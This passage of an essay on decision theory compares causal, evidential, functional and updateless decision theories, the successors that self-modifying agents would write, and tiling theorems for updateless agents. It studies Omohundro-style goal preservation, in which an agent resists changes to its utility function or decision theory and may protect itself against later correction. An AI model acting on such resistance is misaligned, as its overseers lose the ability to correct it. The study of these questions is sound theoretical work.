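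Yudkowsky gave a different reason in 2018, which was that decision theory has several fixed points and CDT develops into son of CDT rather than FDT. He compared this to utility functions. A system that starts with the wrong goals won't acquire the right ones just by becoming more competent, and the same may be true of its decision theory.

This counts against Tyre's suggestion if the system judges each improvement by its current theory, but it doesn't settle what would happen if the system could revise the theory itself. People can be persuaded by an argument even when they have no wish to change their views. Yudkowsky could answer that a powerful system may have no way of responding to arguments that is separate from how it makes choices. If it adopts a conclusion only when its decision theory ranks adopting that conclusion highest, then every revision it makes is also instrumental, and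 it stays at son of CDT.

### More like values or more like beliefs

Tyre's question led to an argument over whether to expect intelligent agents to agree about decision theory. One participant thought that decision theory was probably more like values than like empirical beliefs, so there was no reason to expect sufficiently intelligent beings to converge on a single theory. As evidence, the participant said that CDT and EDT agents would turn themselves into different kinds of agents.

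Another participant thought this extremely unlikely and suggested that greater intelligence would reliably lead an agent to cooperate with copies of itself. The defender of the comparison with values replied that causal agents would rewrite themselves to cooperate with twins, but that their successors would differ from those of evidential agents in other cases. Someone else explained that causal agents would not arrange to cooperate with twins their commitment couldn't affect.

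The critic accepted that agents would not converge completely, but pointed out that their empirical beliefs don't either. Bayesian agents converge only within classes. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and it has landed heads 18 times in 20 tosses. An agent that initially gave the coin a 50% chance of being biased is now at 99.9%. An agent that began at 0.1% is at 61%, and will pass 99.9% if the next 20 tosses go the same way. An agent that began at zero stays at zero however the coin lands. The critic guessed that decision theories fall into similar classes, and that all actual minds may belong to a single class, but said that nobody had studied the question.

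The comparison lacks a counterpart to the coin tosses. A causal and an evidential agent could watch a thousand people play Newcomb's game, agree that those who took one box averaged $990,000 and those who took two averaged $11,000, and still disagree about what to do, because their formulas for expected utility don't make conflicting predictions. Only argument could bring such agents closer together, and no one has shown that arguments accumulate as observations do.

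Both sides also relied mainly on what causal agents would rewrite themselves into. This is evidence about instrumental self-modification, but weak evidence about agents that could change their minds in Dai's way, because a causal agent's successor can differ from an evidential agent's even if one of the two theories is mistaken.

Expected utility theory doesn't settle whether a decision theory is more like a belief or a value. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* observes that people think of beliefs, much more than values, as right or wrong, and links the two roughly to the theory's probabilities and utilities. A decision theory is the rule for combining probabilities and utilities, and two agents can share every unconditional probability and every utility and still combine them differently. The classification matters in practice for a proposal of Yudkowsky's that the post describes, in which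 an AI should work out what an ideal humanity would want by correcting people's false beliefs while respecting their values. Someone carrying out that proposal would have to decide whether a person's two-boxing was an error to correct or a preference to respect.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. On this view, people could still argue about decision theories and might even come to agree, but they would not have discovered something that every capable agent was bound to find. A commenter on Dai's work suggested that the same may be true of philosophy in general, and that humans may just be following habits from their priors and environment. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, replied that this would give people more reason to work out which ways of reasoning they endorse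 before they delegate philosophy to AIs.

DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton think that asking which theory wins offers very little guidance. They argue that, depending on what "winning" means, this test either lets a very wide range of decisions count as rational or introduces an objective that the agent may not share. They conclude that decision theorists also need principles that don't appeal to performance. In the 7am case, for example, FDT wins if we compare the average totals, and the CDT edit wins if we hold the early predictor's box fixed, so the agents would first have to agree on which comparison to use.

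Some of the arguments rest on intuitions about cases. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni asked whether the reason to think of agents as algorithms was that doing so led to a decision theory with intuitive verdicts. A defender of the idea said this was a good description and added that the intuitions were very convincing. They may be convincing to people who have them, but an agent designed without them could follow every step of the argument and see no reason to accept the conclusion.

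### Theories that advise against themselves

An agent may rewrite itself completely without changing its opinion about which decision theory is correct. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of right choice, which is an account of what makes a choice right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for making choices. Meacham says that decision theory is an account of which acts an agent ought to perform, not of how to reason. On this view, CDT can be the true criterion even if causal agents would do better by reasoning differently.

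Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it requires people to make themselves believe some other theory. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that being self-effacing doesn't show that a theory is false. In one of his examples, a robber threatens a man's family, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. The man has a good reason to take the drug, so taking it is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

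A causal theorist can say the same about an agent that edits its code to take one box. Making the edit at 7am is rational, and Schwarz holds that the agent makes no decision when it later takes one box. If the predictor rewarded agents for sincerely believing FDT, a causal agent would try to make itself believe FDT, and CDT would be self-effacing in Parfit's sense. An agent that succeeded would deny that CDT was true, but its denial would be an effect of the reward and not evidence against CDT.

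Gibbard and Harper gave a similar explanation of why causal agents end up poor. If someone predicts behaviour well and pays richly for predicted irrationality, irrational agents will be rich. Meacham doesn't find this very satisfying as a reply to evidential theorists, since it shows only that causal theorists can hold their view consistently. An evidential theorist will answer that the act is rational because it reliably brings a reward in advance. Neither side has given the other a reason to change its view, and agents could converge by argument only if exchanges like this one ended in agreement.

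Yudkowsky and Soares try to break the deadlock by asking what it would be like to live with such a criterion. They imagine people hiding decision theory textbooks from their loved ones, who might be persuaded by the correct theory and do worse as a result.

The causal theorist can accept this without contradiction, though it is odd. If a friend had a scan at 8am, it would be kind to hide every defence of two-boxing from them until the scan was over, just as it might be kind not to tell a nervous performer how large the audience is.

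An agent that can edit its code more than once needs a standard for deciding whether to edit it again, which is a reason to keep both layers. Two agents could have the same program for the afternoon at the 8am scan and different programs by 9am. An agent that still uses CDT to decide on later edits would switch back to taking both boxes after the scan, while one that had come to accept FDT would leave its code alone. One forum commenter argued that if everybody agrees the agent should bind itself to take one box, it would be simpler to drop the distinction and call the resulting behaviour rational. That would be reasonable if the agent could bind itself only once.

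Rob Bensinger, explaining why MIRI worked on decision theory, said that the strange advice CDT and EDT give suggested misunderstandings even about the criterion of right choice. If he is correct, finding a procedure that performs well would not be enough. Two agents might install the same procedure and still disagree about what makes a choice right, as causal and evidential agents do when they commit early. Dai's route would have to bring them to the same criterion.

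### What would let an argument change an agent

A well-known argument about goals suggests that an agent would resist. *AGI Safety Literature Review* traces it back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber and Steve Omohundro in 2007 and 2008. They argued that an agent should not want to change its utility function, because its future self would then achieve less of what the agent values now. The same reasoning extends to decision theories. The causal agent at 7am foresees that the paper might lead it to leave $1,000 behind, which is a loss by its present standard.

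How far the argument applies depends on how the agent values its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares three designs. An "ignorant" agent doesn't realise that changing its policy will change how it acts, so it is indifferent to such changes and might adopt a very bad policy. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so it would want one that is easy to satisfy. A "realistic" agent predicts how it would act after a change and judges those actions by its current utility function. According to one of the paper's theorems, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only safe modifications.

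The theorem assumes that self-modification doesn't itself affect what the agent observes or values. A predictor that reads the agent's code breaks this assumption, so even a realistic agent may want to rewrite itself before facing Newcomb's problem. The other two designs, ignorant and hedonistic agents, don't have the right sort of openness either, because they would let a programming error change them as easily as an argument.

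A more promising design is an agent that is unsure which theory is correct. Suppose it gives CDT and EDT a weight of one-half each and faces a Newcomb predictor that has already acted. CDT favours taking both boxes by $1,000, and EDT favours taking one by $979,000. If the agent can compare these amounts across the two theories, which is debatable, it takes one box, because that option is ahead by 0.5 × $979,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $489,000.

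Suppose someone offers the agent a conclusive argument that is equally likely to favour either theory. If the weights are the agent's probabilities that each theory is correct, it should pay up to $500 to hear the argument, because an argument for EDT would not change its choice, while an argument for CDT would keep it from wrongly leaving $1,000 behind. But if the weights are part of what the agent cares about, the argument cannot correct them. It has a 50% chance of making the agent take both boxes, which is $489,000 worse by the agent's present weights, so the agent should pay up to $244,500 not to hear it.

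| The weights express | Value of hearing the argument |
|---|---|
| how likely each theory is to be correct | +$500 |
| how much the agent cares about each standard | −$244,500 |

The dispute over values and beliefs is therefore partly about how an agent works. An agent has a reason to listen to arguments against its decision theory if it treats the theory as a claim that could be false, and a reason not to if it treats the theory as one of its goals. Neither CDT nor EDT specifies which kind of agent its followers should be, because both are rules for choosing acts and contain no term for the chance that the rule itself is wrong.

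Argument also changes an agent's behavior only if the agent's conclusions about decision theory control what it does, and a causal agent may modify itself so that they don't. The successor that Soares and Fallenstein describe is protected against later changes to its standard, whether they come from the passage of time or from a good argument. It could read the paper on FDT, find no mistake in it, and still take both boxes from the early predictor. An agent that had added only a narrow patch for tomorrow's Newcomb problem would remain as open to persuasion as before.

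## What an evidential agent turns itself into

A causal agent has to commit itself before a predictor acts, while an evidential agent can do so any time before it learns the result. The evidential agent's successor, son of EDT, should therefore do well with some predictions made before the rewrite that son of CDT treats as settled. Evidential agents still have a reason to rewrite themselves, because new information can lead them to make choices that they would earlier have given something up to prevent.

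### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case they call Evidential Blackmail. An AI system that trades on the stock market hears a rumour about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force the executive to resign and cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher, who can perfectly predict the agent, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then works out whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message, and sends the message in only two situations:

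- There is no scandal, and the agent would pay.
- There is a scandal, and the agent would refuse.

The message explains this procedure and asks for the money. An evidential agent that reads it reasons that paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million. So it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, which is why a causal agent refuses.

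Before any message arrives, the evidential agent can compare the two policies:

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | message, lose $100 million | no message, lose $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | no message, lose nothing | message, lose $150 million | $0.6 million |

By EDT, the agent should therefore bind itself to refuse, and should give up as much as $99.6 million to do so. A CDT agent refuses without any rewriting, so here the rewrite makes the evidential agent act like a causal one.

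The evidential agent can make this commitment even after the researcher has investigated the scandal, predicted the agent's response and sent the message, as long as the agent doesn't know whether a message is waiting. Before it knows, it regards a commitment to refuse as good news, because agents that refuse rarely get a message. Once it has read the message, the same commitment looks $50 million worse than paying.

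The case depends on the researcher being an extremely accurate predictor. If the researcher is right 99% of the time about either kind of agent, an agent that refuses will get some messages by mistake, and because scandals are so rare, most of its messages will be mistakes. After reading one, it puts the chance of a scandal at about 28% if it refuses. Refusing costs about $43 million on average and paying costs $100 million, so even an EDT agent refuses. It pays only if the researcher's accuracy is above about 99.8%.

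The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", citing Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept the complaint but not the example, because FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory also take one box. Evidential Blackmail is a better example. An agent that chose its policy before the message arrived would refuse to pay, so paying can't be defended as the policy that makes agents rich.

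### Retro Blackmail for an evidential agent

In Retro Blackmail, where a researcher uses the agent's old code to decide whether to release a virus, the two theories disagree about a rewrite. Let x be the probability of the virus if the agent installs the patch that makes it refuse all demands, and y the probability if it declines the patch. Then:

- Value of installing the patch: −$150 million × x
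- Value of declining it: −$100 million × y

The causal agent uses the same probability for x and y, so it declines. The evidential agent uses probabilities conditional on its choice. The researcher is predicting whether an instance with the old code would accept the patch, and that instance would weigh the same reasons as the agent. If the agent accepts, the instance very probably accepts too.

With a perfect predictor, x is 0 and y is 1, so the evidential agent expects to lose nothing by accepting and $100 million by declining. It would pay up to $100 million for a patch that a causal agent would pay $49 million to avoid. More generally, it accepts whenever y is more than 1.5 times x.

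Soares and Fallenstein remark that EDT is unstable under self-modification for reasons similar to CDT's. An evidential agent does need the patch, because without it the agent would pay once it saw the virus. But EDT, unlike CDT, recommends installing it. If the agent has already seen the virus when it considers the patch, x and y are both 1, and both theories advise declining the patch and paying.

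### Three kinds of prediction

Soares and Fallenstein's rule for a causal agent's successor has a natural evidential counterpart. Write E_t for an expectation based on what the agent believes when it rewrites itself, and E_0 for one based on the prior. The three procedures choose the policy π that maximises:

- Son of CDT: E_t[utility | do(code at t = π)]
- Son of EDT: E_t[utility | code at t = π]
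- UDT 1.1: E_0[utility | π* = π]

Son of EDT considers what the rewrite is evidence for as well as what it causes, but unlike UDT, it uses everything the original EDT agent had learned by time t.

To see how this affects behaviour, suppose an agent rewrites itself at 7am and faces the transparent Newcomb problem at noon. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The table gives each agent's choice on seeing the million, and the average payoff for agents of that kind. (The UDT agent can keep its original code.)

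| | Son of CDT | Son of EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction made after the rewrite | one box, $990,010 | one box, $990,010 | one box, $990,010 |
| Prediction made before the rewrite, result not yet seen | both boxes, $11,000 | one box, $990,010 | one box, $990,010 |
| Result already seen at the rewrite | both boxes, $11,000 | both boxes, $11,000 | one box, $990,010 |

If the predictor scans the agent at 8am, all three agree. If it scans at 6am, only the causal parent regards the prediction as settled. But if the evidential parent looks into the boxes at 6:30, its choice of code gives it no further evidence about their contents, so it writes a successor that takes both boxes.

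Counterfactual mugging gives the same pattern. Suppose Omega has already made its prediction from the agent's old code and the coin has landed, but the agent hasn't seen it. A policy of paying $10 on heads then costs $5 on average and gains nothing under the causal formula. Under the evidential formula it is worth $45, as it was before the toss. Once the agent has seen heads, the policy is worth −$10 under both theories, and only a UDT agent pays.

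An agent can also get uncertain news of the result before it rewrites itself. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, suppose someone who is right 95% of the time looks into the opaque box and tells the agent that the million is there. The evidential agent now values a one-box policy at about $999,000 and a two-box policy at about $162,000, so it still commits to one box. It would switch only if the informant were wrong less than about once in 100,000 reports. Son of EDT can therefore still act like UDT after its parent has heard fairly reliable news.

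Treating settled facts as if they were still open can also be a disadvantage. Everitt and colleagues use a case in which half of all agents carry a parasite that attracts them to cats. The illness it causes has a utility of −10, and petting a kitten has a utility of 1. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time. An evidential agent values petting at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting at 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so it doesn't pet the kitten. A causal agent values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, so it does.

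Any infection happened before the rewrite, and the agent doesn't know whether it has the parasite. Son of EDT would therefore leave the kitten alone, and so would UDT if its policy carried the same evidence. But leaving the kitten alone, or committing to do so, doesn't cure an infection. If these probabilities are right, son of CDT does better than both son of EDT and UDT.

### The parent's correlations

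Son of EDT can differ from an updateless evidential agent even when nobody has seen a result. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that Son of EDT cooperates with agents that were correlated with the original EDT agent, not with agents that are correlated with Son of EDT. To isolate this difference, he assumes that no agent can observe or predict another's choice, and that agents are correlated only because they may be following similar algorithms.

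In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each successor can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each can choose either an updateless evidential agent or a "defect-bot" that never pays. If both choose the updateless agent, the two successors will almost certainly make the same decision. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose the updateless agent. She also thinks her own choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do.

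If Alice deployed the updateless agent, it would cooperate, because it would calculate that cooperating was worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 more than defecting. But Alice expects the same amount from Bob's side whichever successor she deploys. By her evidential standard, the cooperative successor would cost her $1 and bring her no benefit, so she deploys the defect-bot.

The two rules differ in their conditions, "code at t = π" and "π* = π". Alice's decision to install a policy may be evidence about different things from her successor's decision to follow it. This made no difference in the transparent Newcomb problem, because a predictor that has scanned the parent has to work out what successor the parent will write, so the parent's choice is evidence about the prediction.

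Son of EDT therefore has its own cut-off. The rewrite fixes which agents it has a reason to benefit. It will later defect against an agent that reasons exactly as it does if its parent's choice gave no evidence about that agent, unless that agent can observe or predict what it does.

However, the successor may keep learning about its parent's correlations. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol, who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice raises the probability that Bob makes the matching choice by 0.5, Bob's does the same for Carol, and Carol's for Alice. There are no correlations in the other direction. If Alice sends money to Bob, Bob's matching choice is to send money to Carol, which doesn't help Alice. If she sends money to Carol, Bob's matching choice is to send money to Alice. Sending money to Carol is therefore worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to Alice.

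Now suppose each correlation is either complete or absent, with equal probability, and an agent can pay 10 cents to find out which. Alice does best to check whether Carol's choice is evidence about hers, and to pay only if it is. Bob's matching policy is then to check whether Alice's choice is evidence about his, so he pays in just the cases where that link exists. Alice expects 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.90. If she checked her own link to Bob instead, and Bob followed the matching policy by checking his link to Carol, he would pay only half the time. Alice would then expect 0.25 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.15. An evidential parent in Alice's position would therefore build a successor that investigated who could have influenced the parent.

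### Acts and policies as evidence

An agent that doesn't rewrite itself can still treat its future choices as evidence. Everitt and colleagues found two ways to extend EDT to a series of decisions. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed, a its next act and e its next observation. Both theories add up the utility of each possible observation and the value of what follows, weighted by a probability:

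- Action-evidential decision theory uses P(e | h, a).
- Policy-evidential decision theory uses P(e | h, a, the policy the agent will follow afterwards).

Causal decision theory has only one extension to sequences of acts. Everitt and colleagues prove that the probability of the next observation is the same whether one intervenes only on the agent's next act or on its later acts too, because intervening on an act provides no evidence about the act's causes.

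A longer kitten case distinguishes the two versions of evidential decision theory (EDT). The agent can first see a doctor, who charges a fee worth 4 and removes any parasite. An agent that doesn't go meets a kitten 20% of the time if it is infected and always if it is healthy. Under either version of EDT, the agent would not pet the kitten.

The action-evidential agent considers only what skipping the doctor indicates about its health. It estimates that if it skips the doctor, it has about a 43% chance of falling ill, for an expected loss of 4.3, so it pays the doctor. The policy-evidential agent also takes into account that it would leave a kitten alone if it met one. This lowers its estimated chance of illness to about 35%, for an expected loss of 3.5, so it stays at home, even though it may never meet a kitten. The causal agent sees the doctor.

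Policy-evidential theory differs from son of EDT because its agent can't bind itself to a policy. Everitt and colleagues require a policy to be time-consistent, which means that the agent would still choose each step when it got there. If the agent can look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, policy-evidential theory values "look, then take one box" at $990,000, the same as taking one box without looking. But the agent would take both boxes once it had looked, so the time-consistency requirement rules that policy out. A successor that its parent had bound to take one box could look and still take only one.

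The same requirement matters in Evidential Blackmail. A policy-evidential agent that cannot bind itself would like to refuse, but it knows that it would pay after reading the message. It can adopt a policy of refusing only by rewriting itself.

### The case for stopping at son of EDT

Cole Wyeth thinks son of EDT may be good enough. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), he argues that UDT takes consistency too far. An agent that honours every commitment it would once have made acts on its old beliefs, some of which were mistaken. In versions of UDT that also don't update on mathematics, the agent could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about a theorem.

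Wyeth would instead have the agent use EDT and everything it currently knows to choose a policy. This agent should succeed in the Newcomb-like problems it anticipated, which he thinks is as much as one can reasonably ask. He expects it to act about as sensibly as UDT, except perhaps near its creation. He calls the result roughly equivalent to policy-evidential theory, but that holds only if the agent can carry out policies it would later want to abandon.

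He also points out that people who discuss how to build an agent are themselves choosing a policy for it, using what they know about the world. If they reason in a Bayesian way, he doubts that they can find a better theory of agency than son of EDT. I think this supports EDT as a way of choosing a design more than any particular design.

 The designers' calculation might favour an agent that follows UDT.

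Wyeth admits that son of EDT is not a clean decision theory. EDT doesn't tile, so the agent may modify itself in increasingly arcane ways until it has a policy that nobody can understand. He calls the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle", and warns that an agent able to modify itself from its creation could commit itself while it still knew almost nothing. But he suspects that the policy would be intelligible. He also suspects that there may be no unified theory of rationality, in which case people would have to analyse the agent's behaviour one important problem at a time.

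That analysis requires knowing when the agent rewrote itself, what it had learned by then and, if Finnveden is right, which other agents its parent was correlated with. Evidential Blackmail gives us a reason not to trust an EDT agent's decisions once it has received certain kinds of news, and the agent may already have received such news when it chooses its successor. This counts against a possible defence of EDT, that if we trust the agent's decisions, we should also trust its choice of successor.

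### Whether self-knowledge removes the difference

Some philosophers think CDT and EDT disagree only when an agent doesn't know itself well enough. Soares and Fallenstein trace one version of this defence to Ellery Eells, who argued in 1984 that sufficient self-knowledge usually stops an evidential agent from managing the news. In the kitten case, the parasite works by making agents attracted to cats. An agent that notices its own attraction already has the bad news, so petting the kitten gives it no further evidence that it has the parasite. EDT then agrees with CDT that the agent should pet the kitten.

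The argument extends to Newcomb's problem if the agent knows how it is going to choose. Suppose it sets a probability for each act, never quite zero, and a private random draw selects the act. Call these probabilities d. If the agent knows d when it compares its acts, then for any earlier state s:

P(s | a, d) = P(s | d)

The act provides no evidence about s beyond what d already provided, so the causal and evidential formulas give each state the same weight. The two theories therefore rank the acts the same way.

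Suppose the agent knows that it will take one box with 99% probability, and that the predictor has already responded to this probability. If the draw selects both boxes, the agent learns nothing more about their contents, so taking both looks $1,000 better and the agent wants to change d. A choice is ratifiable if the agent would still prefer it after learning that it had made it. Taking one box is therefore not ratifiable, but taking both, apart from rare slips, is.

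An agent could know its choice of edit in the same way. The edit would then be no evidence about a scan the predictor made at 6am, so son of EDT would take both boxes, as son of CDT does. The two successors would agree in all three cases in the table. UDT would still take one box in all of them, if its prior left open which policy it followed.

In Retro Blackmail, whether the agent accepts the patch depends on the researcher's accuracy. If the researcher is perfect and the agent knows it will accept the patch, it expects no virus, so the patch costs nothing and the agent has no reason to change its mind. If the researcher is right 90% of the time, the agent expects a 10% chance of the virus whatever it now does. It declines because the patch would cost it $5 million on average.

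The equation holds only if the random draw is private. A researcher who could foresee the draw would know more than d, and the agent's act would again be evidence about the prediction. With such a researcher in Evidential Blackmail, refusing would still indicate a scandal, however well the agent knew its own probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein present the case as one that Eells's defence doesn't cover, but the defence does work if the researcher knows only d. An agent that knows it nearly always pays can then infer from the message that there is probably no scandal, so it would rather keep its $100 million.

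Self-knowledge also causes a problem for EDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. If it takes the best option, then it has been damaged and should pay a large sum to be reset. EDT may therefore reject the best option because of what could have led the agent to take it, rather than because of anything the option would cause.

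Agents may also lack the necessary self-knowledge. In one attempt to repair the smoking case, half of a group of robots gain 10 from smoking and the other half lose 1. A hunter has a list of the robots that like smoking and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. Each destroyed robot loses 100. The robots act on their preferences but have no beliefs about them. Causal robots that like smoking smoke, but evidential ones hesitate because smoking suggests that they are on the list.

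If every robot smokes by accident 1% of the time, the evidential robots that like smoking end up smoking about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's estimate that it is on the list from about 50% to 60%, and the extra risk exactly cancels the pleasure. Rewriting itself doesn't help the robot, because deciding to become a smoker is just as strong evidence that it is on the list as smoking is.

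Such robots are badly designed, and similar ignorance can also hurt a causal agent. Suppose taking a magic sword is worth 10 to a good person and −90 to an evil one, because it gives evil people a lifelong itch. Now consider a good person who can't tell which kind they are. Under CDT, they should leave the sword unless they are more than 90% sure that they are good. Under EDT, they should take it, because no evil person would ever want to. Some people think leaving the sword is right for someone with so little self-knowledge, so the example doesn't clearly favour EDT.

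Whether the two successors are the same therefore depends on when an agent learns what it will do. An agent that still regards its edit as undecided while it evaluates the options can treat the edit as evidence about old predictions. An agent that knows from long experience how it makes such decisions may know what it will choose before it finishes deliberating, and the edit will then give it little new evidence. EDT doesn't specify which kind of agent to be.

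The possibility of being the predictor's simulation could have the opposite effect. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* suggests that it would make both causal and evidential agents behave updatelessly. If an agent that sees the million thinks there is a one-half chance that it is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 behind is worth about $499,000 more than taking it under either theory.

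| What the agent believes about itself | Old prediction, result not yet seen | Old prediction, result already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Its edit is still undecided | only son of CDT takes both boxes | both successors take both boxes |
| It knows which edit it will make | both successors take both boxes | both successors take both boxes |
| It may be the predictor's simulation | all three take one box | all three take one box |

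The last line assumes that the predictor really does run simulations, and that a simulated agent would care about its real counterpart's money.

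## Which decision theories leave themselves unchanged

Causal and evidential agents both sometimes have reason to replace their own decision theory, as Meacham showed with the transparent boxes and Eve's apple. He also described a kind of rule that avoids both failures. More recently, Demski and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, agents that follow updateless decision theory never strictly prefer to modify themselves. Stable decision theories therefore exist, but there are a great many of them.

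### Choosing by one's initial beliefs

Meacham's rule tells an agent to do whatever it would have bound itself to do at the outset. The rule ranks comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem, by what he calls cohesive expected utility. Let P₀ be the agent's initial probabilities, U₀ its initial utilities, and w a complete way the world might be. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy S is:

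Σ P₀(w : S) × U₀(w)

The colon doesn't specify which kind of probability to use. Conditioning on the agent following S gives an evidential version, while using the probabilities of what following S would cause gives a causal one.

The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to an agent with its present evidence. New evidence can change which act that is but not which strategy ranks highest, so the agent doesn't need to guard against changing its mind later. If the boxes are transparent, an agent following the evidential version leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees the million, even though it never bound itself to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares list Meacham's proposal among earlier ideas that resemble FDT.

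The rule has odd consequences, as Meacham acknowledges. In one of his examples, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. Suppose an evening there without drinking is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 0, and an evening of drinking −100, and she is 90% likely to drink if she goes. CDT and EDT both value going at 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, so under either theory she should stay home. Under cohesive decision theory she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the rule picks her first step on the assumption that she will also take the others.

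Meacham gives a second version for agents that don't remember their initial beliefs. It uses the agent's current utilities and averages over what those beliefs might have been. In counterfactual mugging, the strategy of paying Omega the $10 was worth $45 if the agent's initial probability of heads was 50%. If that probability was 95%, the strategy was worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50. An agent that thinks these two starting points equally likely values the strategy at $20.25, so it pays.

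This version also fits Meacham's definition of a self-recommending rule, which covers only rules that depend on an agent's current beliefs, utilities and options. The first version depends on initial beliefs and utilities, so he is cautious about calling it self-recommending.

Whether agents converge depends a lot on what counts as their initial beliefs. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use whatever beliefs an agent had first. He prefers the agent's "ur-prior", the probabilities it ought to have if it had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think there is only one such prior, so all followers of the evidential version would start from the same probabilities. Subjective Bayesians allow different agents to have different ur-priors, so two followers of the same theory could disagree forever about which strategy is best.

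### A theorem about whole policies

UDT 1.1 resembles the evidential version of Meacham's rule because it picks the policy π with the highest E(u | π* = π), which is the expected value of the agent's utility u given that its actual policy π* is π.

To study whether such an agent would modify itself, Demski and colleagues assume that some of its actions are self-modifying. Each of these actions forces particular responses to particular observations. Each also has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't change the agent. For example, if a robot could alter its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart would be pretending to use the iron.

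Any policy π then has an effective policy, eff(π), that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. The effective policy replaces each edit with that edit's double and includes the forced responses directly. For example, if π is to edit the code tonight so that the agent takes one box tomorrow, eff(π) is to pretend to edit the code tonight and take one box tomorrow.

Their first theorem needs one assumption, which they call Policy Fairness. It makes precise the idea that a problem should not reward or punish agents for how they think:

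If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π* = π₁) = E(u | π* = π₂)

To prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to self-modify, let π be any policy that involves self-modification. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains no edits, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). By Policy Fairness, π and eff(π) have the same expected utility. Therefore, for every policy that involves self-modification, there is one without it that is just as good.

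The agent may still be indifferent between editing itself and staying the same, and a small advantage would break the tie. For example, it would prefer the edit if the edited code ran on cheaper hardware. Policy Fairness excludes this case because the same outward behaviour would have two different values. Demski and colleagues think any tiling theorem needs some assumption of this kind, since otherwise the environment could penalize agents for staying as they are. Their model also requires that edits always work, and it doesn't allow an edit that inspects the current policy and changes it accordingly.

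They are not satisfied with this theorem, because a UDT 1.1 agent settles every response in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it hasn't already made. A powerful agent could hardly plan its whole life this way, and would have to do some new thinking in each situation. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed the Vingean Principle, which says that a good tiling result should cover agents that can't predict what their successors will do.

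Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only when they can prove it meets some standard. To fully trust a successor that reasons the same way, such an agent would have to prove that everything the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent formal system of the relevant kind can prove this about itself in general. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't prove that those agents would approve successors that reason as they do.

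### Trusting a choice not yet made

A UDT 1.0 agent comes closer to meeting the Vingean Principle because it chooses each response separately and may be uncertain about its other responses. For the same reason, it can go wrong with the red and green buttons and may then want to edit itself.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it will press red on the second try. On the first try, red is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 to it and green is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1. Now give it a third option, which is to press green and edit itself so that it presses green the second time as well. That is worth $10, so the agent strictly prefers to modify itself. (The problem would not arise if the agent couldn't tell the two tries apart, because a single response would then cover both.)

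Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Suppose some policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy. Then, for every observation o, the agent must also judge the response π gives to be at least as good as its actual response:

E(u | π*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E(u | π*(o) = its actual response to o)

The agent with the buttons violates this condition. Pressing green twice is better overall than pressing red twice, but the agent values its first green press at $1 and its first red press at $4.50.

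Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination together imply that a UDT 1.0 agent is stable, meaning it never strictly prefers to edit itself. Suppose it did strictly prefer an edit at some observation. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy would be just as good as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the response the effective policy gives at that observation would be at least as good as the edit. But that response isn't an edit, so the agent can't have strictly preferred to edit itself. Demski and colleagues say that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. The theorem doesn't explain why the agent should trust itself.

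Their next theorem replaces Policy Coordination with a set of more specific assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each edit changes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force a further edit |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | An edit is worth the same as pretending to make it, given that the agent responds in the forced way anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent values "whatever my calculation of the best pair of responses selects" at least as highly as the best specific pair |
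| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair |
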